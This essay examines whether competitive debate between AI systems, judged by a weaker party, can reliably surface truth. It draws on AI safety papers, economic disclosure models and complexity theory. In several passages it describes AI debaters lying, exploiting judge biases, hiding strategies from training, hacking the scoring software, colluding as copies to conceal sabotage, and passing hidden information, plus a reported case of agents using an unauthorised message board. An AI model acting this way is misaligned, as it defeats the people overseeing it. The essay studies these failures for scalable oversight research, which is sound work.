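# Whether competitive debate between AI systems can reliably produce truth

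## The question and the argument for competition

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check. Two systems argue against each other about a question, a weaker judge picks the winner, and the winner is rewarded. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems. It is now one of several approaches in scalable oversight, the field that studies how a limited supervisor can evaluate a more capable system. The method depends on the older idea that agents who argue to win rather than to inform can still lead a judge or a community to true conclusions. Lawyers and ambitious scientists are the usual examples.

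Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe a situation in which an AI company might want such a method. The company sends a research question to an AI agent inside an offline data centre. The agent works for about twelve hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and returns something like a research paper. The staff cannot easily tell whether the paper is right, and an agent with goals of its own might sabotage the research by reporting false results. So they train a second version of the same model as a checker and repeatedly hold a debate on whether the paper contains untrue claims. They use the paper only if it is judged true every time. The scenario is hypothetical, and Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety case on this basis.

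Irving and colleagues give the example of two systems debating a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never seen. One system claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The other replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. They keep narrowing the disagreement until a single inference remains, simple enough for the judge to check without understanding all the words in it. The critic cannot then switch to another lemma, because it has already committed itself to where the first mistake lies. Irving and colleagues expected this description to leave readers uneasy, and it probably should, because the judge checks only one step and assumes that a rival with something to gain would have objected to a mistake anywhere else.

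### Debate, consultancy and self-interest

A debate is a contest in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and each earns a reward for winning. The judge is the person or AI model that decides the debate, and is less able or less informed than the debaters. In the strict form, one side can gain only what the other loses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate of this kind. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training that adjusts a model's behaviour to earn more reward, where the reward comes from another model's verdicts. In the paper, one player writes a solution to a mathematics problem, the other criticises it, and the judge model votes eight times. If six votes go to the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

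The phrase "multi-agent debate" usually refers to methods that are not competitive. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes them as having several models discuss a problem in turn and then take a majority vote, in the hope of better reasoning. The models exchange drafts and move towards a common answer. None of them gets a reward for showing that another is wrong, and there is no separate judge to persuade. Such methods may well work, but their success or failure is not evidence about competition.

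The distinction between an advocate and a verifier is not perfectly sharp. In the protocol that Elasky and colleagues test, the critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win or both can lose, so the critic is more of a verifier than an advocate. The 2018 game also lets both debaters give the same answer. Only one of them can win, but neither is assigned a false answer to defend, whereas a court in effect assigns a defence lawyer the case of a guilty client.

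Experimenters usually test whether opposition helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge unopposed. In many experiments the adviser may have to defend a wrong answer. Elasky and colleagues object that this makes consultancy artificially weak, since the adviser has to argue for something it would not endorse. They use "open" consultancy instead, where the adviser defends the answer it came up with. If debate beats an adviser who was forced to lie, the result may show only that judges do worse when advisers are forced to lie.

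A self-interested agent acts for its own reward, such as a win, a payment or credit for a discovery, and values truth only as far as truth earns that reward. An AI model trained to win debates fits this description well enough, whether or not it has motives. As a description of people, it is a contested simplification. In *Can economic approaches to science do away with epistemic virtue?*, Uygun Tunc and Pritchard describe a family of theories on which the social structure of science explains its success, so that virtue in individual scientists is neither necessary nor sufficient. They disagree, and argue from the credibility crisis in science that a community needs a significant proportion of virtuous members to succeed. If they are right, rivalry among scientists has relied on virtue that rivalry does not itself supply, and AI debaters trained only to win might lack it.

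### Mill and the 2018 proposal

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), defended free discussion partly because he thought people have no other way to find out that they are wrong. He argued that we can rely on human judgement only because argument and experience can correct it, so an opinion earns trust by surviving every opportunity to refute it. He added that prevailing opinions seldom hold the whole truth, and that only "the collision of adverse opinions" gives the missing part a chance to emerge. Mill did not expect the partisans to learn much, since discussion often hardens their views. He expected the benefit to go to the "calmer and more disinterested bystander", who in AI debate is the judge. He also thought that very few people can judge intelligently between two sides when only one has an advocate, which is roughly the worry about consultancy. In other ways, the discussion he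 described is quite unlike AI debate. He wanted to hear opponents who "actually believe" what they say, and turned to the devil's advocate only where real opponents did not exist, whereas a self-interested debater will argue for whatever wins. Mill considered it most common for two rival doctrines to each hold part of the truth, and this case has no obvious place in a game with one winner.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in response to a practical problem in training. People can demonstrate some tasks to an AI system, and for harder tasks they can recognise a good result. For still harder tasks, a result may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, so a second system has to point it out; that criticism may have flaws too, and so on. Debate is the limit of this series. Both debaters see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A human judge then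 picks the winner, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. Irving and colleagues argued that the method's value depends on one central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They supported it with a result from complexity theory and a small image-recognition experiment, and said that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. An early theoretical reply, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), observed that in some debates misleading arguments may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer, and asked when debate tracks the truth.

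That claim, the hypothesis under test, compares the difficulty of making a lie that will stand up with the difficulty of showing a given judge that it is a lie. It could be true even if lying is very easy, provided refutation is easier. In principle, the claim also implies that honest answers can be defended, because a false objection to a true answer is itself a lie that the other side can refute. But nobody answers the last speaker in a debate, so this defense works only if the exchange reaches a statement that the judge can assess correctly without further help.

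### What "reliably produces truth" can mean

People who say that debate works, or that it doesn't, may mean any of three things, and evidence for one can be weak evidence for the others.

They may mean that the judge decides better with the debate than without it. Experimenters measure this by comparing verdicts with the ground truth, the correct answer, which they know and withhold from the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges went from 41.3% correct on their prior beliefs to 57.6% after a debate, which still left them wrong more than two times in five. Consultancy brought no such gain. When weaker language models judged, debate mostly failed to help comparably and sometimes lowered accuracy. These measurements also require questions with known answers, often in mathematics or code, whereas debate is meant for questions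 whose answers nobody knows. Mill set mathematics aside as a subject in which all the argument is on one side.

A second meaning is that honesty is the players' best strategy. This is a claim about equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues hoped that in every equilibrium of their game, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could. Their judges were to vote automatically against any debater caught lying. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) explains that this rule, together with the hypothesis that lies are easier to refute than the truth, implies that optimal debaters never lie, though its experiment relaxed the rule. Better verdicts do not guarantee an honest equilibrium. Suppose a judge gets eight debates in ten right and errs on the other two in a way that debaters can foresee. Even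 if this is a great improvement, a self-interested debater should still lie on those two questions.

The most demanding meaning of "reliably" is that the result still holds after the players have been trained to win. A debater that has never practised against a particular judge may fail to exploit that judge's weaknesses only because it has not found them. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic's messages grew longer until it won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured verbose criticism. This is an example of judge exploitation, which means winning by appealing to a judge's regular errors rather than by being right. A limit of up to 150 words on critiques prevented it, and training by debate then kept the judge accurate for much longer than training with a single player did. Kenton and colleagues still think that exploitation is probably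 the default outcome unless designers restrict the players in some way.

In all three senses "truth" means a correct verdict, which is less than one might want, because a debater can use the debate for a purpose of its own even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, note that a debater can usually win in many ways, and so can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In their mathematical model, a debater shades its reports too little to affect who wins, but enough to pass the judge information about something outside the question. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

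### Five conditions

One way to understand the argument that competition produces truth, in any of these senses, is to follow a single falsehood through a debate and ask what must happen for it to lose. The argument seems to have five requirements. A debate between systems that are honest for some other reason might reach the truth without meeting them, but then competition would have contributed little.

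1. Someone gains by exposing each falsehood. Opposed payoffs are there to secure this, since whatever damages one debater's case helps the other's. The condition fails when both sides profit from leaving a falsehood alone, as they might if a well-meaning designer paid both debaters for appearing honest, a change that Irving and colleagues considered and thought would invite collusion.

2. Exposure is affordable. The opponent has to find the flaw and lay it before the judge with the time and computing power it has. Using the same model on both sides helps, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that a weaker one cannot refute. Even so, the condition fails against an obfuscated argument, a false argument that is cheap to produce and whose flaw is too costly for an equally able opponent to find.

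3. The judge recognises a sound exposure. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) makes the point that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge sees it as one, and notes that even trained judges show anchoring and hindsight bias. The judge also has to dismiss unsound objections, and so has to check what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues tried five pairings of debaters and judges, and in the two where debate brought no benefit the judge tended to treat the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. The condition fails when a judge errs in a regular direction, because training can teach debaters that direction, while random errors should wash out.

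4. The competitors find and adopt the strategies that the rules reward. An equilibrium is a property of the rules, and nothing guarantees that a training process will arrive at it. Irving and colleagues imagined a cycle in which both debaters learn honesty, forget how to catch lies for want of practice, and then lose to the first one that goes back to lying. The condition also fails under what Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain highly rewarded strategies so that training cannot reinforce them.

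5. The rules, the judge and the payoffs stay as designed. Everything above takes the game as fixed, but a capable debater is part of the same world as the computers that run the game and the people who score it. The condition fails if, for example, a debater breaks into the debate software and changes the scoring so that both sides win from then on. Debaters may also behave differently once they leave training, which is why Buhl and colleagues would go on debating and retraining for as long as the system is in use. Someone has to look after all this, and if Uygun Tunc and Pritchard are right about science, it may not be enough for the people who do so to be self-interested as well.

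## When rivals reveal what each would hide

Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled the first of these conditions, that someone gains by exposing each falsehood. In their models, one or more informed parties try to influence a less informed decision-maker, and each party cares about the decision rather than the truth. Whether rivalry helps depends heavily on what the parties can prove.

### Talk that nobody can check

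Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied one informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. The message does not directly affect either one's payoff, and the receiver cannot check it. Economists call this cheap talk. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, and the theorem still holds.

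Suppose a homeowner sues a builder over faulty work. The damage is between $0 and $100,000, with every amount equally likely, and only the homeowner knows the figure. The judge wants to award exactly the damage, while the homeowner wants $10,000 more. She cannot credibly name an exact figure. If the judge believed her, she would inflate it, and if the judge deducted $10,000, she would inflate it further. She can credibly report whether the damage is above or below $30,000. The judge then awards the middle of the reported range, $15,000 or $65,000. A homeowner with exactly $30,000 of damage would like $40,000, which is equally far from both awards, so anyone with less damage prefers to report "below" and anyone with more prefers "above". If she wanted an extra $25,000 or more, she could not credibly report anything. Crawford and Sobel showed more generally that talk carries more information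 when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

Most litigants want as much as they can get, so a sensible judge should ignore their bare assertions. Hearing from both a homeowner and the builder she is suing does not help if both know the truth, care only about winning, and can say anything. Each side then has the same moves whether her claim is true or false, so they play the same zero-sum game in both cases. Under best play, her chance of winning is therefore the same too, and the judge learns nothing from the verdict about whether her claim is true.

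For AI debate, this shows that opposition is worthless by itself. Telling the truth has to give the honest debater some move that a liar lacks, such as a quotation the judge can look up or a proof step the judge can check.

### Evidence that a party can withhold but not fake

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into work on cheap talk and work on verifiable evidence, which agents can withhold but cannot fake. Its own subject, as its title suggests, lies between the two. AI debate probably does too, since a judge can usually check some of the debaters' claims but must trust the rest. But competition looks best when evidence is fully verifiable, and a small example shows why.

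The homeowner has a surveyor's report that she can show the judge or withhold, but cannot alter. For simplicity, the damage is equally likely to be $0, $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 or $100,000. She wants the largest award she can get. The judge knows this and knows she has a report.

If the homeowner shows no report, the judge might first assume the average damage, $50,000. But then every homeowner with $60,000 or more of damage would show her report, so the silent ones must have $0, $20,000 or $40,000, which average $20,000. Once a silent homeowner gets only $20,000, one with $40,000 of damage will show her report too. That leaves $0 and $20,000, which average $10,000, so the homeowner with $20,000 will also show hers. Now only a homeowner with no damage has any reason to stay silent. The judge learns the truth in every case from a single self-interested party, without any rival. Economists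 call this process unravelling.

This requires a clever judge, though. A credulous judge infers nothing from silence and awards $50,000 whenever nobody shows him a report, so a lone homeowner with $0, $20,000 or $40,000 of damage will keep quiet and collect $50,000. If the builder also appears, with his own copy of the report and the opposite interest, he will show it when the damage is $20,000, because silence would cost him $30,000. When the damage is $80,000, the homeowner will show it. In each of the six cases one of them gains from disclosure, so the credulous judge always makes the right award without thinking about anyone's motives.

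The result would be the same with a default of $10,000 or $90,000 instead of $50,000, because one side would still gain by correcting the judge whenever he was wrong. It depends on the assumption that every mistake hurts a party who has proof of it. It also holds if the report has many pages and each party picks which to show. If the judge assumes average damage in any room he has not read about, the homeowner produces the pages on the ruined rooms and the builder produces the pages on the sound ones, until no remaining page would change the award.

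Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, concluded that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need competition between them. For an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, competition is not generally enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the need for sophistication and prior knowledge. This is encouraging for AI debate, where the judge is by definition the weaker party.

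But the two sides' interests have to be opposed on each piece of evidence, and a lawsuit guarantees only that they are opposed on the award. If the homeowner paid the builder in cash so that both could avoid tax, neither will produce the page of the contract that mentions it, even if the judge needs that page for another reason.

A judge's scepticism is also less effective when he doesn't know who holds evidence. Suppose half of all homeowners never obtained a report and the judge cannot tell which. He can no longer treat silence as proof of no damage, because an honest homeowner without a report is silent too. The award for silence settles at $40,000, so a homeowner whose report shows $0 or $20,000 can safely hide it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* reaches a similar result in a more general model, where second-order uncertainty (roughly, uncertainty about what another party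 knows) eliminates truth-telling as an equilibrium.

A rival helps, but only partly. If the builder also has a report half the time, independently of the homeowner, the award when both are silent returns to $50,000. The truth then comes out in half of cases, compared with at most a third when the homeowner appears alone. In the other half, the only party who would gain from revealing a report does not have one.

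### What each rival is able to reveal

Both parties in the example have access to the same kind of report, but often each rival can reveal only its own side. Competition can then reduce the information revealed. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that the effect of competition on information is ambiguous in general, and identifies the condition that determines its direction.

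Gentzkow and Kamenica use an example of two drug companies to illustrate the problem. Each company's drug has a one-in-five chance of being good for any given consumer. Half of the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy that drug only if it is more likely than not to be good for them. Each company can either reveal which consumers its drug is good for or reveal nothing. The table gives each company's share of all consumers.

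| | Company B reveals nothing | Company B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company A reveals nothing | A 25%, B 25% | A 40%, B 20% |
| Company A reveals | A 20%, B 40% | A 34%, B 34% |

Whatever company B does, company A sells more by keeping quiet, because a consumer who learns that A's drug is bad for her may go to B. The same is true of B, so both stay silent and consumers learn nothing. Yet both would sell more if both revealed what they know, and a merged company would reveal everything. A regulator who blocked the merger to protect competition would leave consumers less informed.

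This cannot happen if each party, acting alone, can bring about any more informative outcome that all the parties could produce together. Rivals then never end up with an outcome less informative than the one they would have chosen as a cartel, whatever their preferences. If the cartel's choice were more informative than the equilibrium, at least one party would prefer it, because the parties' total payoff is higher there. That party could move to it alone by revealing more, so the original outcome could not have been an equilibrium. In the drug example, the condition holds if each company commissions trials that test both drugs.

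This guarantee is limited. It compares competition with collusion, not with the whole truth, so if colluding parties would reveal nothing, any outcome satisfies the guarantee. Some outcomes are neither more nor less informative than the collusive one, only different. And the guarantee doesn't hold if the parties choose their strategies at random. More competition does tend to produce more information when the parties can choose freely what to find out. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) found this in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, where every sender can choose any signal, including one that correlates with a rival's.

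Two AI debaters with the same abilities who read the same source text seem close to meeting the condition that each can reveal what the other would hide, since either could quote anything the other could. A debate about what one system privately computed or intended would not meet it, because the opponent cannot supply the missing evidence.

People in laboratory experiments also reveal less than the theory predicts. In *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), an experiment with the same title as the theoretical paper, adding a second sender increased the total information revealed and raised the receiver's payoff, but the senders still did not reveal everything.

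### A judge with time for two arguments

So far the judge has been able to take in whatever the parties show. In *Debates and Decisions*, Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein (2001) asked how to design a debate when the judge can hear only two arguments. In their model, each of five facts favours one of two sides with equal probability, which gives 32 possible cases. The right decision is for the side that most of the facts favour. The debaters know all five facts and can show them but cannot fake them.

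If only one debater speaks and shows two facts, the best possible rule leads the judge to the wrong decision in four of the 32 cases. If one debater shows a fact on her side and the opponent answers with one on his, the best rule leads to the wrong decision in three. Under this rule, with the facts numbered 1 to 5, the opponent wins only if he answers fact 1 with fact 2, fact 2 with fact 3 or 5, fact 3 with fact 4, fact 4 with fact 2 or 5, or fact 5 with fact 1 or 4. The first debater wins wrongly if only facts 1 and 2, or only facts 3 and 4, are on her side, and loses wrongly if only facts 1, 3 and 5 are. In every other case, the debater with more facts on their side wins.

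Under this rule, an opponent who answers fact 1 with fact 3 loses, although all five facts have equal weight. The rule requires him to reply with fact 2, and he would have done so if he could, so the judge can infer that fact 2 is against him as well. The judge therefore learns about three facts while hearing only two. This inference depends on having a rival who wants to win. It is less clear that a human or AI judge would follow such an odd rule, or that designers could find its equivalent for a real question, where the facts aren't numbered.

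Short debates cannot settle some questions, even when the debaters are perfectly opposed and all their evidence is genuine. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* includes a limiting case in which the true answer is always 0 or 1, but the judge's belief ends at one half when both debaters play optimally. A debater's only optimal answer is then one half, which gives an expected error of one half. A question about whether an odd or an even number of facts hold would behave like this, because any selection that leaves out even one fact is uninformative.

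### Partisans and neutral investigators

A court also has to get someone to look for evidence. The main alternative to hearing partisans is the inquisitorial procedure, in which a neutral official investigates both sides. In *Advocates*, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999) explained why two partisans may gather more evidence than one neutral investigator, even though the investigator does not want to mislead anyone.

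Their argument depends on how the court pays for the search for evidence. Suppose a search on either side costs 1 unit and succeeds 40% of the time. If evidence turns up for only one side, the court decides for that side. If it turns up for both or neither, the court leaves things as they are. The court cannot observe how hard anyone searched, and can base payment only on its decision.

Suppose a court pays a neutral investigator a fee whenever it decides for either side. One search gives her a 40% chance of the fee. A second search, on the other side, raises that only to 48%, because a second discovery often cancels the first. For the extra 8 percentage points to be worth 1 unit of effort, the fee has to be 12.5 units, so the court pays 6 units on average for 2 units of effort. If the court instead uses two advocates and pays each only when their own side wins, searching raises each advocate's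 chance of a fee from zero to 24%. A fee of about 4.2 units is then enough, and the court pays about 2 units in total on average. If searches succeeded half the time, a second search would not raise the neutral investigator's chance of a fee, so no fee would persuade her to make it. An investigator who found evidence on both sides would also have a reason to hide one piece of it.

The argument is much weaker if the court can pay for evidence directly, or if the investigator takes pride in being thorough. But it applies rather well to AI debate, because training rewards the debaters according to the verdict.

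Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who relies on his own investigation with one who hears both parties. He assumed that the arbitrator knows as much, on average, as the two parties do, and the adversarial procedure was still strictly better. Shin attributes this advantage to how the arbitrator can allocate the burden of proof. If a worker claims unpaid wages and nobody produces a payroll record, the arbitrator can rule against the employer, who was more likely to have one. An arbitrator who searches alone and finds nothing has no comparable reason to favour either side.

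Experiments give a more mixed picture. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) tests Shin's hypothesis about undisclosed facts with laboratory data from a wider project comparing inquisitorial and adversarial procedures. The judge led the questioning in the first, and the parties led it in the second. Block, Parker and two colleagues published the project's main comparison the same year. Its participants took part in mock disputes containing a hidden fact that would hurt one party. The inquisitorial procedure brought out the fact more often when only that party knew anything about it, and the adversarial procedure did better when the opponent had some clue. This makes sense if an opponent's motive to expose the fact helps only once he has some idea of what to ask. A debater who wants to expose a falsehood but doesn't know where to look is in the same position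 as the opponent without a clue.

A common objection to adversarial courts is that the richer side can buy more evidence. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, modelled adversarial and inquisitorial procedures as two ways of estimating a quantity. A neutral investigator averages a sample, while an adversarial court uses the most favourable piece of evidence each party produces. They found that neither regime dominates.

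Unequal resources can distort the adversarial estimate. Suppose the true damage is $100,000 and individual estimates are spread evenly between $50,000 and $150,000. If each side collects nine estimates and shows only the one that helps it most, the two figures will average about $140,000 and $60,000, and a judge who splits the difference will be right on average. If the builder can afford only one estimate, his will average $100,000, and the judge will award about $120,000. A judge who knew how many estimates each side had collected could correct for this, but the parties have no reason to tell him.

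In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains found that the social cost of achieving a given level of justice is always lower under the adversarial procedure. But they thought the inquisitorial procedure might be better overall, because the state controls all spending, whereas individual wealth limits what an adversarial party can investigate. AI debate has an advantage over courts here because a developer can give both debaters the same model and computing budget, but equal budgets do not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

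### Many biased advisers

A debate has two sides, but a person might consult several AI systems from different companies. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked when competition among such advisers could serve a user even if none of them has exactly the user's aims. They give the example of a doctor who consults medical AI models, each sponsored by a drug company. Every model prefers good treatment, other things being equal, but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, averaging the models' preferences cancels out the favouritism and leaves the doctor's own aim.

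Their condition generalises this example by requiring some weighted average of the advisers' preferences to come close to the user's. Mathematically, the user's utility function must lie approximately in the convex hull of the advisers' utility functions. No single adviser's preferences have to be close to the user's, and the user does not have to know the weights.

Suppose the condition holds with an error of at most ε, and one fully candid adviser could teach the user which action is best. Then in every Nash equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser. If she did worse than that in some equilibrium, any adviser could raise her payoff by more than 2ε by switching to complete candour, because she would then do as well as with an aligned adviser. The weighted average of the advisers' payoffs almost matches hers, so it would have to rise too. But no adviser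 can gain by switching in an equilibrium, so the average cannot rise. In a variant of the game, the user tries out the advisers and then uses only the best one, and the guarantee holds without the assumption that candour could teach her the best action.

Collina and colleagues also tested how easily the averaging condition might hold. They had a language model rate ethical scenarios and films under 100 variations of a prompt, and looked for the weighted combination of the results closest to a target set of ratings. The best combination with non-negative weights had about 52% less error than the best single variation on ethics and about 75% less on films. A simple average did poorly, and on films it was worse than the best single variation. In a separate test with opinion polls, a combination of language models' answers came closer to people's opinions than any single model's answers did,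 across a wide range of questions.

The prompt experiments are suggestive, but commercial interests might produce much stronger disagreement than rewording a prompt does. The condition also fails if the advisers share a bias. If every drug company profits when the doctor prescribes something rather than nothing, averaging will not remove the preference for prescribing. Companies that train on similar data, or that all profit from keeping users engaged, might share biases too. The basic model also makes the strong assumption that the user knows how each adviser behaves and responds optimally to all of them, although Collina and colleagues prove a version for users who choose imperfectly.

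### Debaters who care about the truth

Another approach would be to give the debaters some concern for truth in addition to their own interests. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which more concern for truth is not always better. The model has two debaters and no judge. Each debater holds a view on each of several propositions, and each argument rules out some combinations of views. For example, "p, therefore q" rules out every combination in which p is true and q is false. A debater whose combination is ruled out moves to the nearest one that remains.

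Each debater wants true beliefs but dislikes changing its mind. Its payoff is *wv* − *d*, where *v* is the number of true beliefs it has at the end, *d* is the number of times it changed its mind about a proposition, and *w* is the weight it gives to truth. Each is therefore tempted to let the other do the revising. When *w* is low, the debaters refuse to argue and end up right about half of the propositions, as they would by guessing. When *w* is high and debates are short, each argues from things it believes to conclusions it rejects, which forces it to revise its own position and greatly improves accuracy. In somewhat longer debates, one debater still does this while the other free-rides with arguments less likely to change its own opinions.

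In a borderline region between refusing to debate and debating seriously, debaters become less accurate on average as both come to care more about being right. No pair of fixed strategies is an equilibrium there, so each debater chooses at random, as players do in rock, paper, scissors. For that to be an equilibrium, each must choose with odds that leave the other indifferent between its options. As a debater comes to value truth more, its opponent has to work against that aim more often to keep it indifferent. Both debaters therefore use helpful strategies less, which lowers their average accuracy.

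This result is narrow. Accuracy recovers once the weight on truth is high enough, and at the highest weight in Handfield and colleagues' illustrative cases, individual and collective interests no longer conflict. Frequent errors in argument are probably a bigger problem, because they make debaters withdraw over much of the range studied. The model also seems closer to a seminar than to AI debate, since a system trained only to win before a judge has no obvious reason to avoid changing its position unless the judge penalises it for doing so.

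### Copies that may not be rivals

All of these models treat the parties as separate players, and an equilibrium offers no protection against two players who change their strategies together.

In a zero-sum debate, collusion cannot raise both debaters' scores, because each gains only what the other loses. Similarly, if a weighted average of the biased advisers' preferences exactly matches the user's, the advisers with weight in that average cannot all gain by misleading her together, because if she loses, at least one of them must lose too. Collusion is therefore worthwhile only if the colluders have a stake that the scores leave out.

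Two copies of one model might have such a stake. In Buhl and colleagues' data-centre scenario, the checker is a second copy of the model that wrote the research paper. Suppose training has left the model with a preference about what happens after the debate, such as wanting the company to use code that the model has sabotaged. Both copies will then have that preference, and the checker may prefer losing the debate to exposing the sabotage. They might not need a secret channel to coordinate, since each could guess what the other will do by considering what it would do itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a real case in which agents coordinated through a message board nobody had authorised.

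Copies can also fail as rivals without colluding. If both have learned the same mistaken theorem, the critic will miss an error that rests on it, and the judge won't be able to tell whether the critic missed the error or chose not to mention it. A critic from another developer would be less likely to share the blind spot or the hidden preference, but it might also be weaker and miss flaws that a copy would have found.

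*Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) examines collusion among agents who can fabricate information at some cost. Consulting agents with opposed interests publicly, one after another, is the only arrangement that is efficient, robust to collusion and minimal. It requires no mediator, and the decision-maker does not have to commit to a rule in advance. AI debate already has roughly this form. But the result assumes that the agents' interests really are opposed. When a developer assigns two copies of a model to opposite sides, their scores are opposed, but their other interests may be unchanged.

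## How a weak judge can check a long argument

A judge who can check any single step of an argument may not have time to check them all. The economic models involve only a surveyor's report or five facts, but an AI agent that has worked for twelve hours might produce an argument with thousands of steps. In Irving and colleagues' example, the debaters dealt with a long proof by narrowing their dispute to one step. In theory, this works for a very wide range of arguments.

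### A tree of claims

Suppose an AI system claims that a bridge is safe because its deck, piers and foundations are all sound. It supports each of these three sub-claims with three more, and after five levels of sub-claims it reaches 243 statements that the judge can check directly, such as the reading from one sensor. The argument is a tree, with the main claim at the root and these statements as its leaves. If each claim holds only when all three claims beneath it hold, a judge working alone would have to check every leaf.

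In a debate, a critic picks a sub-claim to dispute. The proposer defends it by stating the three claims it rests on, and the critic picks one of those to dispute. After five choices they reach a leaf, a claim at the bottom of the tree, which the judge checks. If the main claim is false, at least one of the three claims beneath it must be false, and the same holds for each false claim further down, so a critic who knows where the falsehood lies can always lead the judge to a false leaf. If the main claim is true, every leaf is true and the critic loses whichever claims it picks. If just one leaf were false, a judge who picked a leaf at random would have a 1 in 243 chance of finding it.

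The judge also has to check that the sub-claims at each level would establish the claim above them, but only along the path the debaters took. Irving and colleagues argue that one path chosen by strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between strong players is evidence about which opening moves were good. This works only if debaters lose whenever they abandon a line of argument or have a single point refuted. Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might find this unintuitive. A judge who has heard one moving argument and one misleading one may still want to believe the moving one.

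Much real evidence does not have this all-or-nothing structure. Ten studies might support a conclusion that would still hold without any one of them. The debaters then need an agreed rule for combining sub-claims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of accepting a statistical assumption if most published papers in a field support it. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters could state their confidence in each point, so that a critic could attack a weak point only if the proposer had overstated it.

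### Halving a long computation

Some arguments look more like a chain than a tree, because each step depends on the one before. Debaters can still turn a chain into a tree by stating the result at the halfway point.

Suppose a bank account starts empty and has 1,024 transactions. The proposer claims that the closing balance is $9,000, but it is really $8,000. The judge has time to look up only one transaction. When the critic disputes the claim, the proposer must state the balance after transaction 512. If it gives the correct figure, there must be a mistake in the second half, because correct arithmetic from a correct balance cannot lead to $9,000. If it gives a wrong figure, there must be a mistake in the first half, because both sides agree that the account started empty. In either case, the critic picks the half that starts with a correct balance and ends with a wrong one.

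They keep halving the remaining 512 transactions in the same way until, after ten halvings in total, they disagree about only one. By then, the proposer might have claimed that the balance was $4,150 before transaction 700 and $5,130 after it. The judge looks up transaction 700, finds a withdrawal of $20, and rules for the critic.

A dishonest proposer can choose where to put the false step, and can change its plan during the debate, but it must have a false step somewhere. The critic's choices cannot make an honest proposer lose, because whichever stretch of the account the critic picks, the search ends at a correct transaction. Doubling the number of transactions adds only one round, so a million transactions need 20 rounds and a billion need 30.

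This kind of game is older than AI debate: *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the study of a weak judge with several provers, one of them assumed honest, to work by Feige and colleagues in the 1980s and 1990s. It also has practical uses. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), a referee helps two parties who disagree about a computation find the single step in dispute, then runs that step itself. *Verde* (2025) applies a similar method for customers who pay outside providers to train a neural network. The referee finds the first training step where two providers' results differ, then the first operation in that step where they differ. These cases are unusually favourable because a computer can settle the last step exactly.

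### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues described the power of debate using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Their judge is limited to polynomial time, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube.

NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time judge can check. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computation takes. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. If a single party gives the judge a proof instead, the method covers only NP. Most computer scientists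 believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

The board game Go, with a limit on the number of turns, shows how a second debater helps the judge. To prove that Black can win from some position, a single party would have to write down Black's answer to every possible sequence of White moves. With ten plausible White moves at each of 20 turns, this comes to 10²⁰ lines of play. Two debaters can play a single game instead. If Black has a winning strategy and follows it, Black wins whatever White tries, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score. Every PSPACE problem can be turned into a game like this, where the answer is "yes" if the first debater can satisfy the judge whatever the second debater replies.

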